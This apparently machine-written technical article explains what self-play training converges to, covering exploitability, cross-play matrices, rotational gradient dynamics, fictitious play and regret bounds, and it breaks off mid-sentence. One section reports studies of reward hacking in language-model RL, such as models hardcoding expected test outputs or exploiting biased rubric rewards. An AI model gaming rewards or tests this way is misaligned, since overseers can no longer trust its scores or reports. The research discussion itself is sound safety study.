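# Predicting the policies that competitive training produces: equilibrium, mixture or product of the training path

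## Self-play and three predictions of what it produces

Self-play trains an AI system by having it compete against copies of itself, earlier versions of itself, or rivals that learn alongside it. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program learned this way, as Schmid (2021) recounts in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, and self-play later produced programs that beat the best humans at chess and Go.

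When a program trains on a fixed task, its score measures its progress. In self-play, the opponent changes whenever the learner does, so the learner can score 50% while improving rapidly, stagnating or getting worse. The kind of player that self-play produces therefore has to be studied separately from its score. This matters for AI safety because the guarantees for debate training and attacker-defender red-teaming, two methods for making AI systems safer, hold at an equilibrium of the game and not necessarily elsewhere.

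### One training step

A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) describes self-play as a loop around one such policy. Before each game, a sampling rule selects an opponent from a pool that holds the current policy and some of its earlier versions. The two play the game to its end and receive a score. A learning rule then adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to good scores become more likely. Another rule determines whether a saved copy of the updated policy, called a checkpoint, joins the pool and whether older checkpoints leave it.

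In the simplest version, naive self-play, the opponent is always the latest copy of the agent. Many systems also use older copies. The agents that reached superhuman play in the video game Dota 2 played 80% of their games against the latest copy and 20% against past versions.

### Value, equilibrium and exploitability

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to do all the arithmetic by hand. These are the payoffs to the player who chooses the row:

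| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. Suppose a policy plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, and trains against a copy of itself. Rock scores 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 per game on average, paper scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and scissors scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the update makes paper more likely. After enough updates the copy also plays mostly paper, and scissors then scores highest.

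Always playing paper is the best response to the policy we started with, meaning that no policy scores higher against that fixed opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing alone. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose each action with probability one third, as Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning*.

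Write $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ for the average payoff to player 1 when the players use policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. In two-player zero-sum games, the most that player 1 can guarantee against every possible opponent equals the least to which player 2 can hold player 1:

$$v = \max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} J(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1} J(\pi_1,\pi_2).$$

This number is the value of the game. It is 0 for rock-paper-scissors, but not for games where one player's position gives an advantage. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 0.67 for the first player in a form of tic-tac-toe where neither player sees the other's marks.

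In two-player zero-sum games, playing an equilibrium policy is equivalent to planning for the worst case. Schmid gives the example of a chess player choosing between a move that wins a pawn whatever the reply and a move that wins a rook against nearly every reply but loses the queen to one. Someone who plans for the worst case takes the pawn. The advantage of an equilibrium policy in these games is that a player who takes both seats equally often cannot lose on average, whoever the opponent is. This guarantee does not hold with three or more players.

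The guarantee also only limits losses and does not ensure that a player exploits a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses uniformly at random breaks even on average against one who always plays rock, although always playing paper would win every game.

Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of the guarantee. It is the amount that a best response wins beyond the value of the game, averaged over the two seats. Let $B_1$ be player 1's average payoff when a best response to $\pi_2$ takes the first seat, and $B_2$ player 1's average payoff when $\pi_1$ meets a best response in the second seat. Then

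$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi) = \frac{(B_1 - v) + (v - B_2)}{2} = \frac{B_1 - B_2}{2}.$$

The value cancels out of the formula, so one can compute exploitability without knowing the value. The starting policy above has an exploitability of 0.3, because paper wins 0.3 per game against it. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, and the uniform policy has 0. Some papers report the sum over both seats without halving it and call that NashConv.

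### Three predictions

The equilibrium prediction is that the last checkpoint of a run is close to a Nash equilibrium. Testing it requires choosing a threshold for "close" before the run, such as an exploitability of at most 0.05 where a win counts 1 and a loss −1. If the prediction holds, policies from two runs should come out about even when they play each other in both seats. They may still play differently, because a zero-sum game can have many equilibria. All of these have the same value, and a player can switch from one to another and still be guaranteed that value. Any opponent, including a policy from another run, refutes the prediction if it reliably beats the last checkpoint by more than the threshold.

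The mixture prediction is that every checkpoint is exploitable but some probability distribution over the checkpoints is not. A player following the distribution draws one checkpoint before each game and uses it until the game ends. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a run might move from nearly always playing rock to nearly always paper to nearly always scissors. Each checkpoint would have an exploitability close to 1, while drawing among the three with equal probability would have an exploitability close to 0. Theory gives reasons to expect something like this, since under some learning rules the average of the strategies converges even though the strategies keep changing. The prediction fails if one checkpoint is unexploitable on its own. It also fails, more worryingly, if some opponent beats even the best mixture.

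Path dependence means that the result varies with the starting weights, the random seed, the order of updates or the stopping time. A cycling run also varies with stopping time, so that variation alone is not enough to distinguish this prediction. It must also claim that neither an equilibrium nor a mixture describes the result. Checkpoints from different seeds or moments must differ by more than measurement error, and the last checkpoint and every mixture over the run's checkpoints must be exploitable. The prediction fails if new seeds and other stopping times keep giving policies with the same strengths and weaknesses.

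None of the three predictions covers the case in which every run arrives at the same exploitable policy, for instance because the learning rule never explores some line of play. An outside opponent would then beat every run, even though the runs agree with one another.

### Mixing inside one network and mixing over networks

A player can randomize within a single network or by choosing at random among several. In rock-paper-scissors, a single network plays a mixed strategy if it gives each action a probability of one third. Some learning methods cannot produce such a network because they always pick the action with the highest estimated value. Rudolph and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy in this game is maximally exploitable. Three deterministic networks, one per action, still form an unexploitable mixture if the player picks one at random, with equal probability, for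 each game. The developer then has to deploy all three, because the last one alone is maximally exploitable.

Averaging the weights of the three networks does not average their strategies, because a network's probabilities are not a linear function of its weights. Suppose a toy network has a single adjustable weight $w$ and gives rock the score $-w$, paper the score 5 and scissors the score $w$. It turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to $e$ raised to the score. The network plays rock 99% of the time with $w=-10$, paper 99% of the time with $w=0$, and scissors 99% of the time with $w=10$. The average of the three strategies is one third each, to three decimal places. But the average of the three weights is 0, which gives the paper network, and an opponent who always plays scissors wins about 0.98 per game against it.

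Averaging the probabilities situation by situation is also wrong once a game has more than one move. Suppose a player chooses between two poker policies with equal chances before each game. The first always bets and then folds to any raise, while the second bets one time in ten and never folds to a raise. When the player has bet and been raised, the first policy is in use ten times in eleven, so the mixture folds 91% of the time. Averaging the two policies' folding probabilities gives 50%. The correct average weights each policy by how often it reaches the situation.

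A separate network can learn to imitate the mixture. In neural fictitious self-play, which Murphy describes, one network learns a best response and a second learns to reproduce the average strategy through supervised training on a record of past actions. The second network needs extra training and introduces its own error.

### Measuring exploitability with a trained opponent

A computer can find the exact best response in games of moderate size. Rudolph and colleagues did this for five games, each with millions of distinguishable situations. It took roughly 30 to 90 seconds per policy, which let them compare learning methods over about 7,000 training runs. Chess, Go and full-scale poker are far too large for this.

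The usual substitute is to freeze the policy and train a new one to beat it. The frozen policy is a fixed part of the new one's environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) developed a general version of this test that combines learning with search. A perfect opponent would win at least as much as the trained one, so the result is only a lower bound on exploitability.

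In Leduc poker, a small game where the exact answer is available, the bound from Timbers and colleagues' neural-network exploiter was 86% of the true figure against a policy that acts at random and 93% against a trained one. Results in larger games were less reassuring. In chess, the exploiter beat a policy from 50,000 updates into training but failed against policies from 100,000 updates onwards. Timbers and colleagues suspected that it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. If so, its failure is weak evidence of how safe the later policies were.

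In Go, they found an effective exploit against an agent whose network alone beat two established Go programs in every game. The exploiter steered play towards final positions that the agent wrongly judged as won. The games used a computer scoring rule that does not remove dead stones as human players would. The flaw in the policy was real but narrow, and exploitability does not measure how narrow a flaw is. A chess program with one obscure losing line is exactly as exploitable as one that resigns on the first move. They therefore proposed also looking at how much training the exploiter needs.

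Recent work uses the same test with explicit budgets. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) trained exploiters against successive checkpoints of Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In the three-player game, the exploiters' average reward fell from about 1.0 per round against an early checkpoint to about 0.25 against later ones. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) trained ten exploiters for each seat, kept the best result, and called the figure a "budgeted lower bound", comparable only with figures from the same budget. Falling exploiter rewards are good evidence of progress but weaker evidence of equilibrium, because they can also fall when weaknesses remain but are harder to find.

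### Cross-play matrices

A cross-play matrix records the results of games between checkpoints from different times or runs. Making one takes less compute than training exploiters and provides different information. The examples below show two invented runs, each with four checkpoints in order of training. Each entry is the row checkpoint's win rate, in percent, against the column checkpoint in a game without draws.

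Steady progress:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| C2 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| C3 | 80 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| C4 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 50 |

A cycle:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 50 | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| C2 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 70 |
| C3 | 30 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| C4 | 50 | 30 | 70 | 50 |

The win rate that a developer sees during naive self-play is that of the current policy against its own copy, which is the table's diagonal and stays at 50% in both runs. Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one doesn't distinguish the runs either, because the newer one wins 70% of the time in both. Only the entries further from the diagonal differ. In the steady run, C4 beats C1 90% of the time. In the cycling run, C4 loses to C2 and ties with C1, so after three rounds of apparent improvement the policy does no better against C1 than C1 does against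 itself. Strategies that beat each other in a circle are called non-transitive, and a rating such as Elo cannot represent them because it assigns one number to each checkpoint.

One can also treat the matrix as a game in which each player chooses a checkpoint, and solve for the equilibrium. For the steady run, the equilibrium is to always play C4. For the cycling run, an equal mixture of C1, C2 and C3 wins exactly 50% against every checkpoint in the table. This fits the mixture prediction but does not confirm it, because the calculation covers only opponents in the table. If a run had produced only a rock player and a paper player, the equilibrium would be to always play paper, and a scissors player would win every game against it. Confirming a mixture requires training an exploiter against the mixture itself. The steady run needs the same test, because all four checkpoints may share a weakness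 that none of them has learned to attack.

Published matrices show both patterns, usually less cleanly. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), the final policy for a simulated boxing game won over 80% of its matches against every earlier checkpoint in the comparison. In the matrix from *ShuttleArena* (2026), a study of simulated badminton, later checkpoints mostly beat earlier ones, but not in a perfect order. Each cell is based on 200 rallies, so a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. This is precise enough to recognise a 70–30 result, but reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,400 rallies per cell. Hernandez and colleagues compared several self-play schemes on a simple game and found that the policies moved in cycles during training.

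*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) shows how badly the diagonal can mislead. Two agents learned a symmetric grid game by playing each other. Between training games 8,000 and 12,000, their win rate against each other stayed near 50%, while one agent's win rate against a random opponent fell from 73.5% to 21.6%. Singh describes the end state as a Nash equilibrium between two narrowly specialised policies. That cannot be right if the payoff is winning or losing, because an equilibrium policy in a symmetric zero-sum game does at least as well on average as any opponent, and this agent lost most of its games to random moves. The two agents had adapted to each other, which is a much weaker condition than equilibrium.

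Head-to-head results between different training methods also fail to show how exploitable the resulting policies are. In a 13-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, Holeček and Lisý saw no difference in win rate between their method and the baselines, although trained exploiters won less than half as much against their method as against the best baseline.

### Repeated seeds

Testing for path dependence requires comparing several training runs that differ only in random seed. Singh fixed the collapse by replacing the learning opponent with a random one in 20% of training games, then trained ten runs with different seeds. After 12,000 games each, their win rates against the random opponent ranged from 55.7% to 93.9%. Most of these figures have an error of about 10 points, which is too small to explain the spread. But the two weakest runs were still improving when training stopped, so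 part of the spread may come from differences in learning speed that longer training would remove.

Sampling several stopping times as well as several seeds helps to separate the two. *The Predictive--Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (2026) compared ten matched pairs of runs in the card game GuanDan at eight points in training. Each pair consisted of a modified training method and a baseline. The modified method's advantage repeatedly changed sign, peaked at different times in different pairs, and had generally disappeared by the end. Anyone who trained one pair and stopped at its peak would have reported an improvement. However, these results measure relative strength, and a cycle also produces large swings in relative strength. Determining whether a cycle caused the swings requires measuring the exploitability of the checkpoints and of their mixtures.

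In games where exploitability can be computed exactly, whether training reaches an equilibrium can depend on the random seed. Rudolph and colleagues tested PSRO, which builds up a population of best responses, on a small board game with hidden moves. Under several settings, it reached a Nash equilibrium with some seeds but not others.

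## How training against an opponent differs from optimising a fixed objective

Most machine learning adjusts a network's weights to lower a single number, the loss, which depends only on those weights. A language model rewarded for correct answers to a fixed set of mathematics problems also trains this way, and its loss is the negative of its average reward. The problems do not change in response to the model, so a falling loss means the model is getting better at solving them.

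A short argument explains why training keeps lowering the loss. Write $w$ for the weights and $L(w)$ for the loss. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. With very small steps the weights follow a smooth path, the gradient flow, and the chain rule gives the rate at which the loss changes along it:

$$\dot w = -\nabla L(w)$$

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \nabla L(w)\cdot\dot w = -\|\nabla L(w)\|^2 \le 0$$

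With a fixed objective, the loss falls at every moment unless the gradient is zero. Training therefore cannot return to weights it has left, because the loss would have to rise on the way back. Each checkpoint has a lower loss than every earlier one, so checkpoints can be ranked by loss. If training settles, it does so where the gradient is zero. Under broad conditions that point is a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss.

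If the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, the argument also holds for larger steps, because every step size below $2/\beta$ still lowers the loss. Real training estimates the gradient from random batches of data, so single steps can raise the loss, and the ranking holds only for checkpoints far enough apart for the noise to average out.

### What a second learner removes

The argument above applies in full to training against a frozen opponent, which Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, treat as an ordinary single-player problem. It fails once the opponent also learns. Let player 1 choose $x$ to lower a loss $f(x,y)$ while player 2 chooses $y$ to raise it, both by gradient steps. Then

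$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\|\nabla_x f\|^2 + \|\nabla_y f\|^2.$$

Player 1's loss falls only while player 1's gradient is larger than player 2's. A rising loss may mean that player 1 is getting worse, or only that player 2 is improving faster.

Some other function might still fall throughout training, even though neither player's loss does. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, found a way to tell when one exists. Stack the players' gradients, each taken with respect to that player's own weights, into one vector $\xi$. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\xi$, and its entry in row $a$, column $b$ gives the change in the push on weight $a$ when weight $b$ moves. Any square matrix splits in exactly one way into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

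$$J = S + A,\qquad S=\tfrac12(J+J^{\top}),\qquad A=\tfrac12(J-J^{\top}).$$

With a single loss, $J$ is its matrix of second derivatives. The order of differentiation does not matter, so $J$ is symmetric and $A$ is zero. In a game, weights $a$ and $b$ may belong to players with different losses, so $J$ may not be symmetric.

The two parts have different effects near an equilibrium. Let $d$ be the displacement of the joint weights from it. To a first approximation $\dot d = -Jd$, and the squared distance changes at the rate

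$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12\|d\|^2 = -d^{\top}Jd = -d^{\top}Sd,$$

because $d^{\top}Ad$ is zero for every antisymmetric matrix. The symmetric part pulls the weights in or pushes them out, while the antisymmetric part turns them around the equilibrium without changing the distance.

If $A$ is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game. This means there is a single function $\phi$, the potential, whose gradient with respect to each player's weights equals the gradient of that player's own loss. The simplest case is a team whose members share one loss. All the players together perform gradient descent on $\phi$, so, as with a fixed objective, $\phi$ falls throughout training and ranks the checkpoints. This guarantee applies only to $\phi$, and descent can still move away from a Nash equilibrium. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two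 players, one controlling $x$ and the other $y$, who both want to lower $xy$. The point $x=y=0$ is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing only their own variable, but descent moves away from it because the players can lower $xy$ by changing both variables together.

Zero-sum games are a long way from this case. With one weight per player, the Jacobian of a zero-sum game is

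$$J=\begin{pmatrix} f_{xx} & f_{xy}\\ -f_{xy} & -f_{yy}\end{pmatrix},$$

where subscripts denote second derivatives. Each player's own curvature lies in the symmetric part and the whole interaction between the players lies in the antisymmetric part. The same holds with many weights. A zero-sum game therefore has a potential only if $f_{xy}$ is zero everywhere, which means that neither player's best choice depends on what the other does. Letcher and colleagues' example of a zero-sum game with a potential, $f=x^2+y^2$, is of this kind.

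The split is only a local description. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) points out that it depends on the coordinates used for the weights, and that not every game is the sum of a potential game and a purely rotational one.

### The game $f(x,y)=xy$

The smallest game with pure rotation has the payoff $f(x,y)=xy$, where player 1 lowers $f$ through $x$ and player 2 raises it through $y$. The equilibrium is $x=y=0$. With a step size of 0.1 and simultaneous moves, the updates are

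$$x' = x - 0.1\,y,\qquad y' = y + 0.1\,x.$$

Squaring and adding gives $x'^2+y'^2 = 1.01\,(x^2+y^2)$. Each step turns the pair by about 5.7 degrees around the equilibrium and multiplies its distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 1.005. If both players instead descend the shared loss $(x^2+y^2)/2$ with the same step size, each step multiplies the distance by 0.9. Both runs below start at $x=1$, $y=0$.

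| Steps | $f=xy$ in the game | Distance in the game | Distance with the shared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | −0.62 | 1.13 | 0.07 |
| 50 | −0.42 | 1.28 | 0.005 |
| 75 | 0.72 | 1.45 | 0.0004 |
| 100 | 1.20 | 1.64 | 0.00003 |

A developer who saw only player 1's loss would report progress at step 25 and failure at step 100, although the pair moved steadily away from equilibrium the whole time.

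Smaller steps do not make the pair converge. A thousand steps of 0.01 cover the same training time as a hundred steps of 0.1 and leave the pair at a distance of 1.05. As the steps shrink, the path approaches a circle on which $x^2+y^2$ stays constant. *Characterizing Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (Kim and Bailey, 2025) describes this limit as the motion of a weight on a frictionless spring. If the players take turns instead of moving simultaneously, the pair cycles around the equilibrium without drifting outwards. Zhong and colleagues observed similar orbits when policies for matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors trained against their latest opponents.

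Rotation also forces players to take small steps in games where gradient training does converge. Adding a mild pull towards the equilibrium gives $f = xy + 0.05x^2 - 0.05y^2$, for which gradient steps converge only if the step size is below about 0.2. If both players instead descend the shared loss $0.05(x^2+y^2)$, which has the same pull without the rotation, they converge for any step size below 20. Balduzzi and colleagues list this need for very small steps as one of three problems with gradient descent in games, alongside cycles and the lack of a single measure of progress.

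### How far one can predict a fixed-objective run

Reinforcement learning on language models is a good test of the fixed-objective case, because developers have now run it at great scale. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, modelled the pass rate $R_C$ on held-out mathematics problems after an amount of compute $C$ as

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max}-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

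Here $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, $R_{\max}$ the ceiling, $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ the compute that yields half the total gain, and $B$ the steepness of the curve. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model closely matched the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours when extrapolated. Three independent runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other. The forecasts worked for stable recipes, but some of the alternatives tested became unstable as training went on.

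Even the weights can be predictable. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) split the change in each weight matrix into components and kept only the largest. That component recovered about 99% of the gain in reasoning performance. It also moved along a nearly straight line, so they could forecast its later position from early checkpoints with an average error below 5%. Gradient descent on one loss need not follow a straight line, so this is an empirical finding about these models and doesn't follow from the argument above. The same forecast would fail in the $xy$ game, where extending the first step in a straight line for 100 steps leads to $(1, 10)$, but the pair actually ends near $(-1.41, -0.85)$.

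Other repeated runs agree closely on scores. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three nearly identical runs of an 8-billion-parameter coding agent scored 20.2% to 21.8% on the main tasks and 26.5% to 28.5% on unfamiliar ones. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained programming models with three seeds per setting. The standard deviation of the pass rate was at most about 0.5 percentage points for 32-billion-parameter models and 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter ones.

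Some training recipes are less steady. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent with an added reward for predicting what would happen next. Depending on the seed, the agent either collapsed and did not recover or reached the study's best result for that reward signal. The paper presents the existence of two distinct end states as a hypothesis because the evidence comes from six runs.

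### Path dependence with one objective

A loss ranks checkpoints with different losses and is silent about checkpoints with equal ones. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed what reinforcement learning does with such ties. In their model, a policy is a mixture of fixed behaviours, where behaviour $i$ has probability $w_i$ and average reward $r_i$. Training adjusts a score $\eta_i$ for each behaviour, which the softmax function turns into the probability. The average reward is $\bar r=\sum_i w_i r_i$, and gradient ascent on it gives

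$$\dot\eta_i = w_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

Behaviours with less than the highest reward die out. If behaviours 1 and 2 both earn the highest reward $r^*$, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities grows at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_1}{w_2} = (w_1-w_2)(r^*-\bar r).$$

The behaviour that starts out more likely therefore increases its share of the successes, even though both earn the same reward. Suppose a policy fails in 90% of attempts, succeeds by method 1 in 6% and succeeds by method 2 in 4%. Under these equations, by the time failures have fallen to 1%, method 1 accounts for about 92% of the successes, up from 60%. If the two starting probabilities were swapped, method 2 would reach that share instead, and the reward curve would be exactly the same.

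Chance can affect the outcome of training, just as the starting point can. In *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post by the AI alignment group Geodesic, simulated runs began with two equally good actions that were equally likely. The updates used random samples of actions, and whichever action came up more often in the first few steps tended to take over. Larger batches and lower learning rates reduced the spread between runs. Both analyses use tiny models with a particular mathematical form, and Geodesic says that they do not prove the effect in language models.

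Some experiments with real networks fit the pattern. *EASE-KV* (2026) trained a policy to allocate memory by choosing from a set of numbered adjustments. From one starting point, the policy learned to choose 0 in 85% of cases and reached 75.5% accuracy. Trained from scratch, it learned to choose −4 in 81% of cases and reached 73.5%. Changing only the seed can also change behaviour. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) trained a language model to decide when to speak up in a group conversation, and measured how much its decisions depended on the content of its written reasoning. The measure was the share of decisions that changed when the second half of the reasoning was replaced with filler text, minus the share that changed when that half was removed. Three runs with the same reward gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant, so anyone who trained only one run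 could have confidently drawn a conclusion with the wrong sign.

The dependence on seeds can also fade with scale. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the word predictions of language models that differed only in seed. The predictions grew more alike early in training, then moved apart. They slowly came together again in all but the smallest models, and did so faster in larger ones.

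### A predictable score can hide unpredictable behaviour

The gap is clearest in reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on deliberately biased rewards, such as one that favours self-praise. In several settings the reward kept rising while the score without the bias stalled or fell. In two other settings no hacking appeared, possibly because the models rarely produced the favoured behaviour and so had little chance to learn that it was rewarded.

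The early frequency of a behaviour does not reliably predict its later frequency either. In one environment in *SimHack* (2026), many early programs that passed only the example tests were honest but wrong. Far fewer contained hardcoded answers, such as a function that returned the expected result for three known inputs and zero for everything else. Hardcoding nevertheless came to dominate training. Training may have amplified it because a model can repeat hardcoding across problems, whereas a flawed attempt passes the examples only sometimes.

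The starting model also matters. *Countdown-Code* (2026) put several models through the same training and then measured reward hacking on a separate programming benchmark. The rate reached 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 17% for Qwen3-8B. In Geodesic's simulations, a policy could solve 80% of tasks honestly or all of them by hacking. Policies that rarely hacked at the start learned the honest method first, but switched to hacking after enough further training. When one behaviour earns more reward than another, the starting point may therefore affect only how long the higher-reward behaviour takes to become dominant.

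Barzdukas and colleagues also built a case in which success in training does not predict performance elsewhere. They taught a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions under one of two names, Alice or Bob. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on label A alone raised accuracy on that label from 40% to 63% and lowered accuracy on label B from 40% to zero, although the questions were the same under both labels. The result was consistent across five seeds. They designed the model to fail in this way, so the experiment shows that such a failure can happen but not how common it is.

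### Telling the effect of competition from ordinary variation

Path dependence already exists with a fixed objective. The difference with a learning opponent is that the quantity training improves is no longer the one that ranks checkpoints. In zero-sum games, exploitability still ranks every checkpoint, but gradient steps do not reliably lower it. If the players in the $xy$ game may choose only numbers between −2 and 2, exploitability is $|x|+|y|$. It starts at 1, rises to 1.47 by step 8, falls to 1.11 by step 16 and reaches 2.26 by step 100. A developer cannot assume that the latest checkpoint is the best and has to measure exploitability separately, which means training an exploiter each time.

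This also changes what we can conclude from differences between seeds. Win rates varied far more across Singh's ten grid-game runs than the one or two points typical of the language-model runs above, but the tasks, networks and scores differ too much for the comparison to show that competition caused the wider spread. A fairer control would fix the objective by training the same network from the same seeds against a frozen opponent, then compare the spread in final strength. Any extra variation with a learning opponent would then come from the coupling between the players. A return to an earlier strategy is more direct evidence of coupling, because gradient flow on a fixed loss cannot produce such a return from any seed.

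## Standard learning rules: policies that cycle and averages that converge

With very small steps, the players in the $xy$ game circled the equilibrium without reaching it, so their average position over a full turn was the equilibrium. Learning rules much older than deep learning show the same contrast between the current policy and the average. These rules are simple enough that mathematicians have proved their long-run behavior, in two-player zero-sum games and in more general games.

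### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each player assumes that the opponent will go on choosing actions as often as in the past. Before each round, a player counts the opponent's past actions and plays a best response to those frequencies. If $A$ is the table of the player's payoffs and $n_t$ lists how often the opponent has chosen each action in $t$ rounds, the next action is

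$$i_{t+1}\in\arg\max_i\,(A\,n_t)_i .$$

The number $(A\,n_t)_i$ is the total that action $i$ would have earned against everything the opponent has played so far.

Suppose two players use this rule in rock-paper-scissors. Both start with rock, and a player who faces a tie repeats the previous action. After round 1, paper has the highest total, so both switch to paper. They stay with it until scissors has overtaken it, and so on:

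| Rounds | Both players choose | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 2–4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | 0.50 |
| 5–10 | Scissors | 1, 3, 6 | 0.30 |
| 11–19 | Rock | 10, 3, 6 | 0.21 |
| 20–31 | Paper | 10, 15, 6 | 0.16 |
| 32–46 | Scissors | 10, 15, 21 | 0.13 |

From the third run on, each run is three rounds longer than the one before. The total number of rounds grows much faster than the run length, so each run changes the averages less than the previous one. After 10,000 rounds, the average strategy has an exploitability of about 0.008, but the players are in the middle of a run of 246 identical choices, and an opponent who knew the current choice would win every game.

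Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Her proof is by induction on the number of actions. She divides play into long blocks and tracks the gap, which is the total amount that the two players' best responses would have won against past play. If some action is never a best response during a block, the players are in effect playing a smaller game, for which the induction has already shown that the gap grows very slowly. If every action is a best response at some point in the block, the actions' total payoffs against past play are close together at the end of it, because no total can change by more than a fixed amount per round. This limits the gap, however large it was before. The exploitability of the averages is the gap divided by the number of rounds, and it therefore falls to zero.

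This proof guarantees only very slow convergence. When the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, exploitability falls at least as fast as $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$. With ten actions each, halving it could take $2^{18}$, or about 260,000, times as many rounds under this bound. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is always $t^{-1/2}$, as it is in rock-paper-scissors. In *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025), Wang disproved this with a game of ten actions in which exploitability falls only as $t^{-1/3}$. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then constructed, for every whole number $k$ from 2 upwards, a game with rate $t^{-1/k}$. Their game for $k=4$ has 20 actions per player, and reducing exploitability tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds. These games are designed to be slow, and experiments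 on ordinary games had long seemed to support Karlin's rate. But a proof that averages converge does not guarantee that they get close to equilibrium within a practical training run.

### Why low regret is enough for the averages

A more general argument covers many learning rules at once. A player's regret is the difference between what the best single action would have earned over all rounds, in hindsight, and what the player actually earned. Let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be the two players' strategies in round $t$, and let player 1's payoff be $x_t^{\top}Ay_t$, which player 2 pays. After $T$ rounds the regrets are

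$$R_1=\max_x\sum_{t=1}^{T}x^{\top}Ay_t-\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_t^{\top}Ay_t,\qquad R_2=\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_t^{\top}Ay_t-\min_y\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_t^{\top}Ay .$$

The payoffs that the players actually received appear once with each sign, so they cancel when we add the two regrets. Write $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the average strategies. Dividing by $2T$ leaves

$$\frac{R_1+R_2}{2T}=\frac12\Big(\max_x x^{\top}A\bar y-\min_y \bar x^{\top}Ay\Big)=\mathrm{expl}(\bar x,\bar y).$$

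The exploitability of the averages is therefore exactly half the players' combined regret per round. If the combined regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the averages approach equilibrium. *Optimism Without Regularization* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) also starts from this standard result.

The formula does not constrain the strategy in any single round. Suppose two players both play rock, then paper, then scissors, and repeat this forever. Each player earns zero over every set of three rounds, and any fixed action would also have earned zero, so neither has any regret after a full set. Their average strategies are then at equilibrium, even though the strategy in each round is as exploitable as possible.

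The argument requires a zero-sum game, so that the received payoffs cancel. It also requires low regret from both players together. By Robinson's theorem, fictitious play meets this second condition against itself, but it does not do so against every opponent. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, an opponent who predicts a fictitious player's next choice wins 1 every round. The better of the two fixed choices would at least have broken even, so the fictitious player's regret averages at least 1 per round.

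### Multiplicative weights

Multiplicative weights has low regret against any opponent, because it changes probabilities gradually instead of jumping to the best response. Let $v_i(t)$ be the payoff that action $i$ would have earned in round $t$. The next strategy is

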